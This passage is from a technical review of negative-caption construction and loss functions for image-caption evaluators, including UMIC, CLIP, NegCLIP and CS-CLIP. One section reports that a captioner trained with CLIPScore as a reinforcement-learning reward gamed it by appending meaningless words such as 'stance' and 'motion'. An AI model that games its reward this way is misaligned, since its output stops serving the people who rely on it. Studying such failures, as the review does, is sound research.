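CS-CLIP could have passed the test by scoring shorter descriptions higher. To rule this out, Kargi and colleagues also made a version of each description with a true detail added. A model then had to score the version with the true detail highest and the version with the false detail lowest. CS-CLIP did this 58.2% of the time and CLIP 18.9%. Ordering the three versions at random would succeed about 16.7% of the time.

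The gain is smaller when a different language model writes the test foils. CS-CLIP's training and the main test both used foils by Qwen. On a test with foils by Mistral, CS-CLIP's accuracy was 67.2%. CLIP, which was trained on neither set of foils, also scored lower on the Mistral test (28.6%) than on the main test, so familiarity with Qwen's wording doesn't fully explain the difference. A version of CS-CLIP trained on Mistral's foils did worse than the original even on the Mistral test. So the quality of the foils seems to matter more than whether the training and test foils come from the same model.

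### Swaps that leave the caption true

A word swap can produce a false negative in three ways. The replacement may be a synonym, such as "sofa" for "couch", or a hypernym (a more general word), such as "child" for "girl". It may also describe something true that the original caption didn't mention. For example, if the girl in "a woman hugging a girl who is holding a suitcase" is also holding a doll, the caption is still correct when "doll" replaces "suitcase".

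Synonyms and hypernyms are the easier cases, because a program can look them up in WordNet, a database of word meanings. For "jacket" it finds "coat", "cover" and "apparel", and the program can exclude them all. But *Revisiting Image-Language Networks for Open-ended Phrase Detection* (2018) reports that an earlier method with such a filter still produced many false negatives. (Some developers make synonym swaps on purpose, as correct examples: *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) changes "standing" to "upright".)

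Gupta, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning for Weakly Supervised Phrase Grounding*, filter with a language model instead. For the caption "A man is walking on a beach", "woman" is a good replacement for "man", "car" is implausible and "person" is still true. The method hides the noun *s* and has BERT suggest the 30 likeliest words for the remaining context *c*. BERT then sees the complete caption and again gives each candidate *s*′ a probability for that position. The program ranks the candidates by

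*p*(*s*′ | *c*) / *q*(*s*′ | *s*, *c*)

and keeps the top 25. The numerator *p* is high if the word fits the sentence. The denominator *q* is high if the word is also likely when BERT can see the original noun, which suggests that it means much the same. Suppose that *p* is 0.10 for "woman" and 0.05 for "person", and that *q* is 0.01 and 0.10. The ratios are 10 and 0.5, so "woman" ranks far above "person".

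Gupta and colleagues used these negatives to train a model that finds the part of an image a phrase refers to. Its accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than with random captions as negatives. However, their filter can't catch replacements that are true of the image but not mentioned in the caption. For example, one caption describes a man in shorts and a hat holding on to a small boy and a dog. The filter accepted "glasses" and "beard" as replacements for "shorts", though the man may well have either.

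Catching such cases requires more information about the picture. With COCO, a simple check would be to reject any replacement that appears in one of the image's other captions. Scene graphs contain more detail, but annotators don't mark everything.

Another option is to use a model that can see the image. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) gives Qwen2-VL both the picture and the caption, and asks for five similar captions that each get at least one important visual detail wrong, such as an object, number, colour, action, relationship or the scene. *FINER* (2026) has a text-only model write the negatives, then uses a vision model to check them. In one case the vision model was confident that the negative "ground" was in the image, so the text model replaced it with "ceiling". People then verified the results.

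Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, combine several of these filters. Their captions are for testing models, not training them, and come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with scene graphs. To replace one object, attribute or relation, the program works as follows:

1. **Collect candidates.** One language model proposes 15 replacements, another fills the gap in 30 ways, and the program adds up to 40 common words from Visual Genome.
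2. **Remove words that may still be true.** It rejects synonyms, more general and more specific words, and things that look alike, such as a cup and a mug. It also rejects anything already in the image's scene graph.
3. **Remove odd combinations.** A new object must have occurred at least twice in Visual Genome with the attribute that the caption gives it.
4. **Compare the sentences.** Two language models estimate how likely the original and the negative are as English sentences. For objects and attributes, the program keeps the negative only if the average difference in log-probability is at most 5, which is a factor of about 150. For relations the limit is 8.

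Three annotators then saw a sample of the images, each with the original caption and one negative, and chose the original about 94% of the time. The other 6% doesn't directly measure false negatives, because annotators can make mistakes and, when both captions are true, may still pick the original by luck.

Training data usually gets much less checking. Kargi and colleagues used a text-only model to write the foils for CS-CLIP. They instructed it to avoid synonyms and automatically removed obvious paraphrases. They later had a vision model check 1,000 of these foils against the images, and it classified 24.6% as true (26.4% of the entity foils and 22.8% of the relation foils).

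These rates are rough because the vision model was unreliable. On a separate set of 816 human judgements, it agreed with people in 80.3% of entity cases but only 55.8% of relation cases. Automatic filtering has a built-in limit here, since a model that could reliably tell which swaps are false would already be a good evaluator for this kind of error.

Lee and colleagues don't describe a filter for UMIC's swaps or give an error rate. The rate is probably well below a quarter, because a random noun from the whole dictionary is seldom true of the picture. CS-CLIP improved greatly even though perhaps a quarter of its foils were true, so false negatives don't necessarily ruin the training. Kargi and colleagues point out that the improvement doesn't prove the errors harmless, and they didn't train a version on cleaner foils for comparison.

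## Captions taken from other images

A program can also make a negative by taking an unchanged caption from another image. The caption reads well because a person wrote it. If the program chooses captions at random, the same sentences appear equally often as positives and as negatives, so the evaluator can't rely on wording alone and has to compare the caption with the image. This comparison has to be closer when the image resembles the one the caption came from.

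### Random captions

The simplest method picks a random caption from the dataset, which is nearly always false for the image. *ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) searched COCO's test set for captions that fit images other than their own. It found that an average of 17.9 of the 25,000 captions fit a given image, including its own five. A random caption from another image therefore fits about once in 2,000 draws. The true rate is somewhat higher, because people checked only the most likely matches.

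Most random captions are easy negatives, and UNITER's original training already included a great many of them. The survey *Vision Language Transformers* (2023) reports that most models of this type learn to tell true pairs from random ones in much the same way. UMIC's loss is zero once the correct caption outscores the negative by 0.2, so a random caption that UNITER already scores near 0 usually doesn't change the model.

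Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Which Negatives Matter?*, measured how quickly a model stops learning from such negatives. They fine-tuned a version of CLIP for long captions on batches of 128 images with their descriptions, using every other description in the batch as a negative. Within the first pass through the data, the standard loss was below 0.001 on 80% of the batches they measured. Over ten passes, its gradient, which determines how the model is adjusted, was exactly zero in 47% of measurements. Yet early in the same run, the model still picked the wrong image for about a fifth of the test captions. Those errors mostly involved very similar descriptions, which seldom appear in the same random batch.

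### Captions of similar images

Lee and colleagues therefore use a random caption only half the time. The other half of the time, they use VSE++, an image–text retrieval model, to find the three images most similar to the given one, and take a reference caption from one of them. Each reference caption gets four negatives, one from each rule, so about one in eight of UMIC's negatives comes from a similar image.

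Other developers also mix easy and hard captions. When Chen and colleagues trained UNITER for retrieval, they gave each correct pair two random negatives and two hard ones. To find the hard negatives, they had the model score a random sample of mismatched pairs and kept the 20 highest-scoring sentences for each image. Cui and colleagues instead varied how similar the other image had to be to the original.

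*VSE++* (Faghri, Fleet and colleagues, 2017) owes its accuracy largely to hard negatives. It starts from a loss that adds up the errors on all the wrong captions in a batch. Many small errors can then outweigh one large one, even though a single wrong caption that outscores the right one is enough to make a search rank a wrong caption first. *VSE++* therefore counts only the highest-scoring wrong caption for each image and the highest-scoring wrong image for each caption. With the best image encoder tested, the share of images for which the model ranked a correct caption first rose from 56.0% to 64.6% in a test with 1,000 images.

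Faghri and colleagues look for the hardest negative only within the batch, partly to save computation. If *M* is the batch size, the chance that a batch contains none of the hardest 10% of captions for an image is

0.9^(*M* − 1)

In a random batch of 128, the chance that none of the other images' captions is among the hardest 10% of negatives is less than one in 600,000, so the model nearly always gets a fairly hard negative. But the chance that the batch contains one of the hardest 0.1% is only about 12%. Faghri and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the hardest "wrong" captions may describe the image better than its own caption does.

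UMIC has less of this protection because its program searches for the closest images. Many of the about 83,000 images in its training set show nearly the same thing.

### How similarity produces false negatives

The table below uses invented captions and scores for the photograph of two giraffes. The reference caption, "two giraffes standing next to each other in a field", scores 0.90. The last column gives UMIC's loss.

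| Source of the negative | Caption | True of the photograph? | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image | a man swinging a baseball bat at a ball | no | 0.10 | 0 |
| Similar image | a giraffe eating leaves from a tall tree | no | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Near-duplicate image | two giraffes standing on the grass | yes | 0.88 | 0.18 |

The evaluator learns nothing from the random caption, while the similar image's caption is a good hard negative. The near-duplicate's caption adds the most to the loss even though it is correct, so training will widen the score gap between two correct captions until it reaches 0.2.

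The example that Lee and colleagues print may have this problem. For a picture of a woman hugging a girl who is holding a suitcase, the hard negative is "a very small cute child by a suitcase". This caption leaves out the woman, but it is true if the girl is small.

They took the idea of similar-image sets from *Compare and Reweight* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020). Wang and colleagues used the sets to help captioning systems write more distinctive captions, because accurate captions are often so generic that they would also suit similar images. For the same reason, captions taken from similar images need care when used as negatives.

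Chun and colleagues' retrained copy of VSE++ ranks a correct caption first for 41.5% of images by COCO's own labels, and for 64.3% by the corrected labels, which cover about a quarter of those images. So roughly 39% of its apparent mistakes were captions that people accepted.

To correct the labels, Chun and colleagues took the five best matches from each of five other retrieval models and asked crowd workers whether each caption described the image. The table gives the workers' answers for PVSE, which also trains on the hardest negative in each batch.

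| PVSE's rank | Yes | Partly yes | Mostly no | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.3% | 31.7% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 34.5% | 36.9% | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 30.9% | 39.2% | 19.6% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 28.0% | 39.2% | 20.5% | 12.3% |

Captions that are closer matches are more often true. These figures include COCO's own pairs, which models often rank first, so they overstate the risk that a caption taken from another image is true, especially in the top row. Even at rank 5, where fewer of COCO's own pairs remain, only about one match in eight was clearly rejected.

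Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues (2020) came closer to UMIC's procedure in *Crisscrossed Captions*. They had people rate the similarity of pairs of COCO images and of pairs of captions. They then paired images with captions of their closest partners, and five people rated each new match from 0 to 5. Their test set contains 19,833 such matches. Chun and colleagues count 35,585 pairs with a rating of at least 3. Nearly all of COCO's 25,000 original pairs must be among them, since their average rating is 4.85. So about 10,600 of the new matches, just over half, were also rated at least 3.

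Both studies use generous standards. On Parekh and colleagues' scale, a 3 means important details may still be different or missing. Chun and colleagues count "partly yes" as a match, and their list for one photograph includes both "Four zebras eating grass on a field" and "Herd of five zebras grazing in a field". At least one of these captions must be wrong and would make an excellent negative.

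Neither study gives UMIC's own error rate. UMIC takes any of the similar image's captions, not the one that best fits the given picture, which makes false negatives less likely. But its training set has more than 16 times as many images as the test set in these studies, so the three nearest images are probably closer matches for the given picture. If a fifth to a half of the retrieved captions were true, the true ones would make up about 3 to 6% of UMIC's negatives.

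One way to lower the risk is to avoid the hardest negatives. Chun and colleagues compared three versions of PVSE, trained with the hardest negatives, with "semi-hard" ones (normally close captions that don't yet outscore the correct one), and without any selection. By COCO's labels, the hardest negatives did best, with a correct first result 60.6% of the time, against 59.9% for semi-hard and 54.9% without selection. By the corrected labels and a score for the whole ranking, semi-hard negatives did best with 36.6, against 35.8 for the hardest and 33.3 without selection. The gap between the hardest and semi-hard negatives is small on both measures and could be chance, but semi-hard negatives seem to bring most of the benefit of selection.

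Another way is to use what the dataset already records. *Learning to Represent Image and Text with Denotation Graph* (2020) uses a graph that links each phrase to all the images it is known to describe, and skips those images when pairing the phrase with a random one. With COCO, a program could skip images that contain exactly the same kinds of object as the given image. Among the pairs that Chun and colleagues checked, this rule would exclude about 60% of the captions that fit the image, but about 40% of the captions it excluded would be false and so useful as negatives.

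### Topic and accuracy

Retrieved captions can cover errors that UMIC's other rules miss. When Chun and colleagues' workers answered "partly yes" or "mostly no" because a caption described the main objects wrongly, the errors they marked most often were number (25%), colour or material (20%) and action (15%). The keyword rule can't produce a wrong number, but a similar photograph may well have the caption "three giraffes in a field". This may help explain UMIC's low score for that mistake.

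Random captions mostly teach the evaluator to recognise the topic. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, work out which score is ideal when the program draws negatives independently of the image. Apart from a constant for each image, it is

score = log [ *p*(caption | image) / *p*(caption) ]

Here *p*(caption | image) is how often the caption occurs with this image, and *p*(caption) is how often it occurs in the whole dataset. This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, measures how strongly the caption and the image are associated, which is not quite the same as whether the caption is correct.

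Suppose 90% of the captions for our photograph are about giraffes, compared with 1% of all captions. Suppose also that 95% of captions are correct, whatever the image or topic.

| Caption about giraffes | Share for this image | Share in the dataset | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 | 90 |
| Incorrect | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | 90 |

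The accuracy rate cancels out, so both captions get the same score, log 90 or about 4.5. Suppose instead that the negatives are edited copies, where each edit turns a correct caption into an incorrect one on the same topic, or the reverse. The ideal score of the correct caption is then higher by log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9, even though 5% of the originals are wrong.

The tie depends on errors being equally common for every image. In practice, people seldom write "three giraffes" under a picture of two, so that caption has a weaker association with the picture than "two giraffes". With unlimited data, an evaluator could learn the difference from random captions alone. But if only 1% of captions mention giraffes, 99 out of 100 random negatives for this photograph don't describe how many there are. Li and colleagues' proof also uses a logistic loss, while UMIC uses a margin loss, so the proof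 is only a guide for UMIC. It is still consistent with the limited value of random captions in practice. A model that Li and colleagues trained only on random captions did no better than an untrained one.

Using captions of similar images as negatives changes the ideal score, because the denominator in Li and colleagues' more general result is the caption's frequency among the negatives. If 90% of the captions for the similar images are also about giraffes, the topic contributes a ratio of 1, and only details that distinguish the photograph from the similar images can raise the score. This favours accuracy, but it also scores correct, generic captions too low. "Giraffes in a field" deserves only a small deduction, but it fits the similar images just as well, so it earns no more credit than its topic does.

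Off-image captions teach an evaluator almost nothing about grammar, whichever image they come from. Both sentences in each comparison are normally well formed, so fluency cancels out, as accuracy does in the table. This training therefore does not lower the score of a caption with a repeated word, such as "two giraffes standing in a field field".

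## Captions with broken grammar

UMIC learns about grammar from its other two rules, which supply half of its negatives.

### UMIC's two rules

The first rule samples 30% of the words in a reference caption and repeats or removes each one with equal probability. Lee and colleagues wrote this rule because some captions contained repeated words and others were incomplete sentences.

The second rule shuffles the words. Lee and colleagues don't cite any captions with this error. They want the model to consider the structure of the whole sentence, not only the words for visible things.

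The table shows both rules applied to "a woman hugging a girl who is holding a suitcase". The first result is from Lee and colleagues' paper. The others are invented examples of what the rules could produce.

| Rule | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or remove | a woman hugging a girl is holding a suitcase suitcase | ungrammatical |
| Repeat or remove | a woman hugging a girl holding a suitcase | false negative |
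| Reorder | suitcase a holding girl is a who woman a hugging | ungrammatical |
| Reorder | a girl hugging a woman who is holding a suitcase | grammatical but false |
| Reorder | a girl who is holding a suitcase hugging a woman | false negative |

In the second row, the program removed "who" and "is", which the sentence doesn't need. The caption in the last row is still true because a hug is mutual.

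Such accidents are rare. If each word independently has a 30% chance of being sampled, the chance of removing exactly "who" and "is" is 0.15² × 0.7⁸, or about one in 770. Some captions have more words that can be removed safely: "two giraffes standing next to each other in a field" is still correct without "two", "standing" or both. The program would make one of these removals, and no other changes, about 1.3% of the time. As with keyword swaps, it is more likely that nothing changes, since the program samples none of the words in a ten-word caption about one time in 35 (0.7¹⁰). Correct reorderings are rarer still, since the ten words of the suitcase caption have 604,800 different orders and very few of them make sense. False negatives are therefore a much smaller problem here than with captions of similar images.

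### Captions as bags of words

CLIP and similar models treat a caption almost as a bag of words, meaning a list of its words that ignores their order. The best-known evidence is *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), which gave each model an image, its caption and four reordered copies of the caption. For example, one copy of "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" was "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene". Another copy moved whole groups of three words.

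On COCO captions, CLIP scored the original caption above its scrambled copies 46% of the time, X-VLM 36%, BLIP 32% and Flava 4%. Guessing, or ignoring word order completely, would give about 20%, so the phrase "bag of words" exaggerates a little. CLIP is somewhat sensitive to word order. Flava must be too, because its result is far below 20%, but it usually gave a scrambled copy the higher score.

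Another test swapped the two things in a relation, changing "the horse is eating the grass" to "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP's accuracy averaged 59% across relations, compared with 50% for guessing. BLIP assigned "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then shuffled the words of every caption in COCO's test set and had the models match captions to images. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 34% of the images, down from 50% with the original captions. BLIP fell from 81% to 69%. The paper calls such losses marginal, which understates CLIP's, but both models kept most of their accuracy without the original word order. Training on the same matching task therefore does little to teach a model word order. Doveh and colleagues described the same shortcut for attributes.

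Kargi and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis suggesting that CLIP's two encoders may each record which attribute belongs to which object, but that the cosine similarity between their outputs doesn't reliably reflect this. CLIPScore uses only the cosine similarity, so the information in the encoders is of little help to it.

### NegCLIP

As a remedy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO with a negative for each caption, and called the result NegCLIP. A program makes each negative by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases within the caption. For example, "a horse is eating grass and a zebra is drinking water" may become "a zebra is eating grass and a horse is drinking water". Most of these sentences are grammatical but false, so they are more like the swapped phrases in the section on keywords than UMIC's scrambled captions. NegCLIP's loss treats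 each negative as an extra wrong caption for its image. The training batches also include similar images with their captions.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The middle column is for a copy of CLIP that had the same further training, but without the swapped captions or the similar images.

| Test | CLIP | Further training only | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order, COCO | 46 | 36 | 86 |
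| Word order, Flickr30k | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| Relations | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Attributes | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 75 | 74 | 72 |

More training on good captions made CLIP worse at word order, so NegCLIP's improvement must come from the negatives. Most of the reorderings in the test are unlike NegCLIP's swaps, which means that training on grammatical swaps also helped with scrambled sentences.

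NegCLIP's 81% on relations is less impressive than it looks, because it is an average that counts every relation equally, however many test questions each one has. Nearly two-thirds of the questions are about "to the left of" and "to the right of", and NegCLIP scored 50% on both, the same as guessing.

### Scrambled captions and UMIC

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether evaluators detect scrambled sentences. They used a language model to turn roughly 214,000 questions and answers about images into sentences, then shuffled the words of each. CLIPScore failed to score the original above the shuffled version in 34% of cases. PAC-S, whose developers trained CLIP further on extra correct image-caption pairs, failed in 43%. UMIC failed in only 9%.

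PAC-S's result fits what happened to CLIP when Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained it on good captions alone. UMIC had an advantage because its training included shuffled captions, although the sentences in this test were of a different kind. Ahmadi and Agrawal didn't test UNITER without UMIC's training, so some of UMIC's lead may be due to UNITER itself.

They also compared sentences that named one, two or three objects in the picture, such as "There is a person and a sports ball". On average, CLIPScore gave shuffled sentences with three objects a higher score (0.540) than well-formed sentences with two (0.512). UMIC's averages for well-formed sentences were all higher than those for shuffled ones. But its averages for well-formed sentences hardly changed with the number of objects (0.205, 0.212 and 0.195), as one would expect from an evaluator whose negatives include no correct but incomplete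 captions.

### A captioner that learned to please CLIP

An evaluator that judges grammar poorly does more damage when developers use its score to train a captioning system. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) wanted captions more detailed than COCO's references. They first trained a captioner to predict the reference captions, then continued with reinforcement learning, using CLIPScore as the reward. For each image, the captioner generated two captions using different search methods. Training made the first more likely if its reward was higher than the second's, and less likely if it was lower.

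The captions became more detailed but less grammatical. One about moored boats ended "mountain horizon horizon area horizon ear motion". The words "motion", "stance" and "area" appeared at the end of captions for many kinds of pictures, including those of zebras, elephants and aeroplanes. Presumably these words raise CLIP's similarity score for many images.

Cho and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training, which never involved modelling language. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) instead attributes it to the noisy web captions CLIP learned from, though both explanations could be true.

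To repair the grammar, Cho and colleagues added a grammar head, a small network that takes CLIP's text vector and estimates the probability *g* that the caption is grammatical. It never sees the image. The correct examples were reference captions, and the incorrect ones were reference captions that a program had spoiled with one of five operations, chosen at random:

- **Repeat.** Copy a run of one to three words and insert it in one to three random places.
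- **Remove.** Delete a run of one to three words.
- **Insert.** Add one to three random words from the vocabulary.
- **Swap.** Replace one to three words with random words from the vocabulary. (Despite the name, no words change places.)
- **Shuffle.** Put all the words in a random order.

The swap operation can mislead a model that is given only the text. For example, it might change "a girl holding a suitcase" to "a girl holding an umbrella", which is grammatical but would be labeled ungrammatical. UMIC's keyword rule makes the same kind of change, but its label means that the caption is worse for this image, which is usually true.

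Cho and colleagues trained the head and CLIP's text encoder together, keeping CLIP's usual loss and leaving the image encoder unchanged. The new reward for a caption *c* and an image *v* was

*R*(*c*, *v*) = 2 × CLIPScore(*c*, *v*) + *g*(*c*)

A caption can gain up to 1 point from better grammar, as much as from a 0.5 increase in CLIPScore. This is a strong incentive, because the average CLIPScores of all the captioners in the study ranged only from 0.758 to 0.860.

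The table shows the results on COCO. CIDEr is multiplied by 100, as usual. R@1 is the percentage of captions for which a search with CLIP returns the right image first.

| Training | CIDEr | CLIPScore | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference captions only | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8 |
| CIDEr reward | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9 |
| CLIPScore reward | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5 |
| CLIPScore and grammar reward | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8 |

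The grammar head raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0. CIDEr measures overlap with the reference captions, not grammar itself, so part of the gain may come from captions closer to COCO's style, which the head had learned to reward.

At the same time, R@1 fell from 42.5 to 35.8. This drop may not reflect a loss of detail, because the search model was itself a version of CLIP and may have responded to words like "stance" just as the reward did. Cho and colleagues also had people write phrases about the background, objects and relations in 1,000 images, and measured what share of the words in these phrases each captioner used. With the grammar head, this share rose from 20.8% to 21.8% for backgrounds and from 24.9% to 27.5% for relations, and fell from 26.4% to 25.5% for objects. So the captions seem to have kept most of the detail people care about.

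The human evaluation doesn't show whether the grammar head improved the grammar. For 50 images, ten crowd workers per criterion compared the new captions with those from two other captioners, one trained on reference captions alone and one trained with the CIDEr reward. They didn't compare captions with and without the grammar head, and fluency wasn't among the five criteria. Overall, the workers preferred the new captions to those of the CIDEr captioner by 51.0% to 30.8%, with the rest ties. Against the captioner trained on references alone, the margin was 49.0% to 41.8%, which could be due to chance with about 500 judgements.

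Better evidence comes from *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024), which counted repetitions in the captions. With the CLIPScore reward alone, Cho and colleagues' captioner repeated an average of 5.6 words per caption. With the grammar head, it repeated slightly fewer than Moratelli and colleagues' own system, which averaged 2.7. The head evidently removed most of the repetition. However, in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (2024), people preferred captions from a newer CLIP-based method to those from the grammar-head version more than 55% of the time.

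### Do captioning systems make these errors?

Captioners with ordinary training rarely write ungrammatical captions, as Kasai and colleagues' fluency ratings showed. Even GPT-J, the early language model that wrote Ahmadi and Agrawal's sentences, made few mistakes. Annotators checked 2,000 of its sentences and marked 30 as ungrammatical.

Moratelli and colleagues' counts are consistent with this. The captioner that they trained only on reference captions repeated an average of 1.5 words per caption, but many of these were probably harmless repeats of "a". It repeated a two-word sequence only about once in nine captions, while the captioner that Cho and colleagues trained with CLIPScore alone did so an average of 1.5 times per caption.

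The grammar rules matter more if the evaluator will be used as a reward. Reinforcement learning exploits whatever the evaluator fails to penalize, so errors that were once rare can become common within a few training steps.

Even then, the rules reproduce the errors only roughly. Moratelli and colleagues describe three typical failures under a CLIP reward: captions that stop too early ("a man playing with a cat in"), a doubled last word, and a repeated idea ("a cat in the garden and a cat in the garden"). UMIC's first rule can produce the first two, but it is very unlikely to produce the third because it repeats only single words. Randomly reordered captions resemble none of the three failures. Moratelli and colleagues got better results by using a captioner's own bad output as negatives.

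Cho and colleagues' repaired captions contain subtler mistakes. One describes "a person walking on a bike", and another has a single zebra "standing together". Each phrase is grammatical by itself, and an evaluator does not learn to penalize such mistakes from captions whose words were doubled, deleted or shuffled at random.

### Scoring grammar separately

UMIC gives each caption a single score, so a developer can't tell whether a caption lost points for its grammar or its content. Its training also uses the same margin of 0.2 for a caption with a repeated word as for one about something else entirely, though unrelated content is a far worse fault.

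A separate grammar score avoids both problems, and it doesn't need the image, because a caption's grammar doesn't depend on what the image shows. SMURF, a 2021 metric that Ahmadi and Agrawal mention, scores fluency separately, and Zhou and colleagues use a separate error detector for audio captions.

Cho and colleagues designed their sum of the two scores as a reward, and it would make a poor evaluator because any fluent sentence earns a full point. Suppose that "two giraffes standing in a field field" has a CLIPScore of 0.75 and a grammar score of 0.2, and that "a man swinging a baseball bat at a ball" has 0.40 and 1.0 for the same photograph. The sums are 1.7 and 1.8, so the baseball caption ranks higher. Subtracting a small penalty for bad grammar, as Kasai and colleagues' raters did, would keep the giraffe caption ahead.

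## Ranking and contrastive losses

For each reference caption, UMIC's four rules produce four captions that should score lower. A loss function turns these comparisons into a number that is high when the scores are wrong and low when they are right. Training changes the evaluator's weights to reduce the loss. The gradient determines the direction and size of each change, so a comparison with a gradient of zero contributes nothing to it.

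### UMIC's margin loss

UMIC's output layer computes a weighted sum *z* of the numbers in UNITER's joint summary of image and caption. A sigmoid function then converts *z* to a score between 0 and 1:

*S* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Lee and colleagues train the model with a margin ranking loss:

loss = max(0, *M* − (*S*(correct) − *S*(negative)))

The margin *M* is 0.2. The loss compares only two captions at a time and has no softmax, although their paper calls this contrastive learning.

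Each training group has one correct caption and its four negatives. In this invented example, the correct caption scores 0.80 and the negatives get the scores below.

| Negative | Score | Correct caption's lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped keyword | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Repeated word | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Changed word order | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Caption of another image | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |

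Only the first two pairs produce a gradient. The next training step will tend to raise the score of the correct caption and lower the scores of the keyword-swapped caption and the one with a repeated word. The gradient is the same size for both negatives' scores, although one has three times the loss of the other, because the loss has a slope of 1 wherever it is above zero.

The sigmoid weakens the push when scores are close to 0 or 1. Its slope is *S*(1 − *S*), which is about 0.19 at a score of 0.75 but only 0.02 at 0.98. If the correct caption scores 0.99 and a negative scores 0.98, the loss is 0.19, close to its value for a tie, but the push on the negative is only about a tenth as strong as in the table. Training therefore corrects highly confident mistakes slowly.

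Lee and colleagues trained UMIC for at most 4,000 steps and kept the version with the lowest loss on a separate set of COCO captions. That loss also requires negatives, which were presumably made with the same four rules. If so, one can't tell from the loss whether the model has learned to judge captions or only to recognise those made by the rules.

### Three other losses

**Binary cross-entropy** treats each caption separately. The correct caption has the label 1 and every negative has the label 0:

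loss = −log *S*(correct) − Σ log(1 − *S*(negative))

(All logarithms here are natural.) This is the usual loss for classifiers, such as the one by Cui and colleagues. It never reaches zero, so every negative keeps producing a gradient. It also pushes all negatives towards a score of 0, whether they have one wrong word or describe something else. Unlike UMIC's loss, it produces a large gradient for confident mistakes. The gradient with respect to *z* for a negative equals its score, so a negative that scores 0.98 has a gradient of 0.98.

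**The logistic loss** compares two captions, as the margin loss does, but has no cut-off:

loss = log(1 + e^(−β(*S*(correct) − *S*(negative))))

The pairwise ranking loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. A constant, β, sets how quickly the probability changes with that difference.

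**The softmax contrastive loss** compares the correct caption with all the negatives at once:

loss = −log [ e^(β*S*(correct)) / (e^(β*S*(correct)) + Σ e^(β*S*(negative))) ]

The fraction is the correct caption's share of the total. Each negative's share determines how hard the loss pushes its score down. The shares add up to 1, so a very hard negative gets most of the push and leaves little for the others.

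The next table shows the three losses for the scores from the example, with β = 10 for the logistic and softmax losses. With β = 1, scores between 0 and 1 would be too close together, so even a correct caption at 1 and a negative at 0 would have a logistic loss of 0.31.

| Negative | Score | Cross-entropy | Logistic loss | Softmax share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped keyword | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.47 | 32% |
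| Repeated word | 0.65 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 12% |
| Changed word order | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 4% |
| Caption of another image | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.4% |

The correct caption adds 0.22 to the cross-entropy. Its softmax probability is 0.52, so the softmax loss for the group is −log 0.52, or about 0.65. The logistic losses add up to 0.76.

All four negatives still produce a gradient, but the off-image caption's is tiny under the logistic and softmax losses. In practice, easy negatives have almost no effect under these losses either, though the effect fades less abruptly than under the margin loss. A larger β makes it fade more abruptly. With β = 100, about the value CLIP uses for its cosines, the softmax loss for this group is only 0.007, although the correct caption scores just 0.05 higher than the keyword-swapped one. UMIC's margin loss is still positive for that pair.

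NegCLIP applies the softmax loss to whole batches. In CLIP's usual training, each batch contains *N* images and their *N* captions, and the model learns to match each image to its caption and each caption to its image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues add one generated negative per caption, so the model now chooses among 2*N* captions for each image. The generated negatives are left out when the model matches captions to images, because they have no matching image. They therefore appear only as wrong answers, while every real caption is the right answer for one image and a wrong answer for the rest.

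Kargi and colleagues train CS-CLIP with this loss on whole captions and add a similar one, at half the weight, for entity and relation units. The second loss trains the model to match each image to its own unit, such as "brown horse", from among the units of all 128 images in the batch and one matched foil, such as "white horse". CS-CLIP compares the foil only with its own image, whereas NegCLIP compares its negatives with every image in the batch.

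Some developers combine the two approaches. *Generative Universal Multimodal Retrieval with Dual-role Identifiers* (2026) adds a margin loss to a contrastive loss with equal weight, but applies the margin only to the hardest negative in the batch.

### What the score leaves undetermined

UMIC's loss is zero whenever the correct caption scores at least 0.2 higher than every negative. It doesn't rank the negatives against each other. An evaluator could score "a man swinging a baseball bat at a ball" above "three giraffes standing in a field" for the photograph of two giraffes and still have zero loss. If it ranks them sensibly, it must have learned to do so from UNITER's earlier training or from other captions.

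The loss also never compares captions of different images. A correct caption that scores 0.30 produces no loss if its negatives score below 0.10, even though a bad caption of another image could also score 0.30. This matters on every test set except PASCAL-50S, because the others use Kendall's tau, which ranks the captions of all images together.

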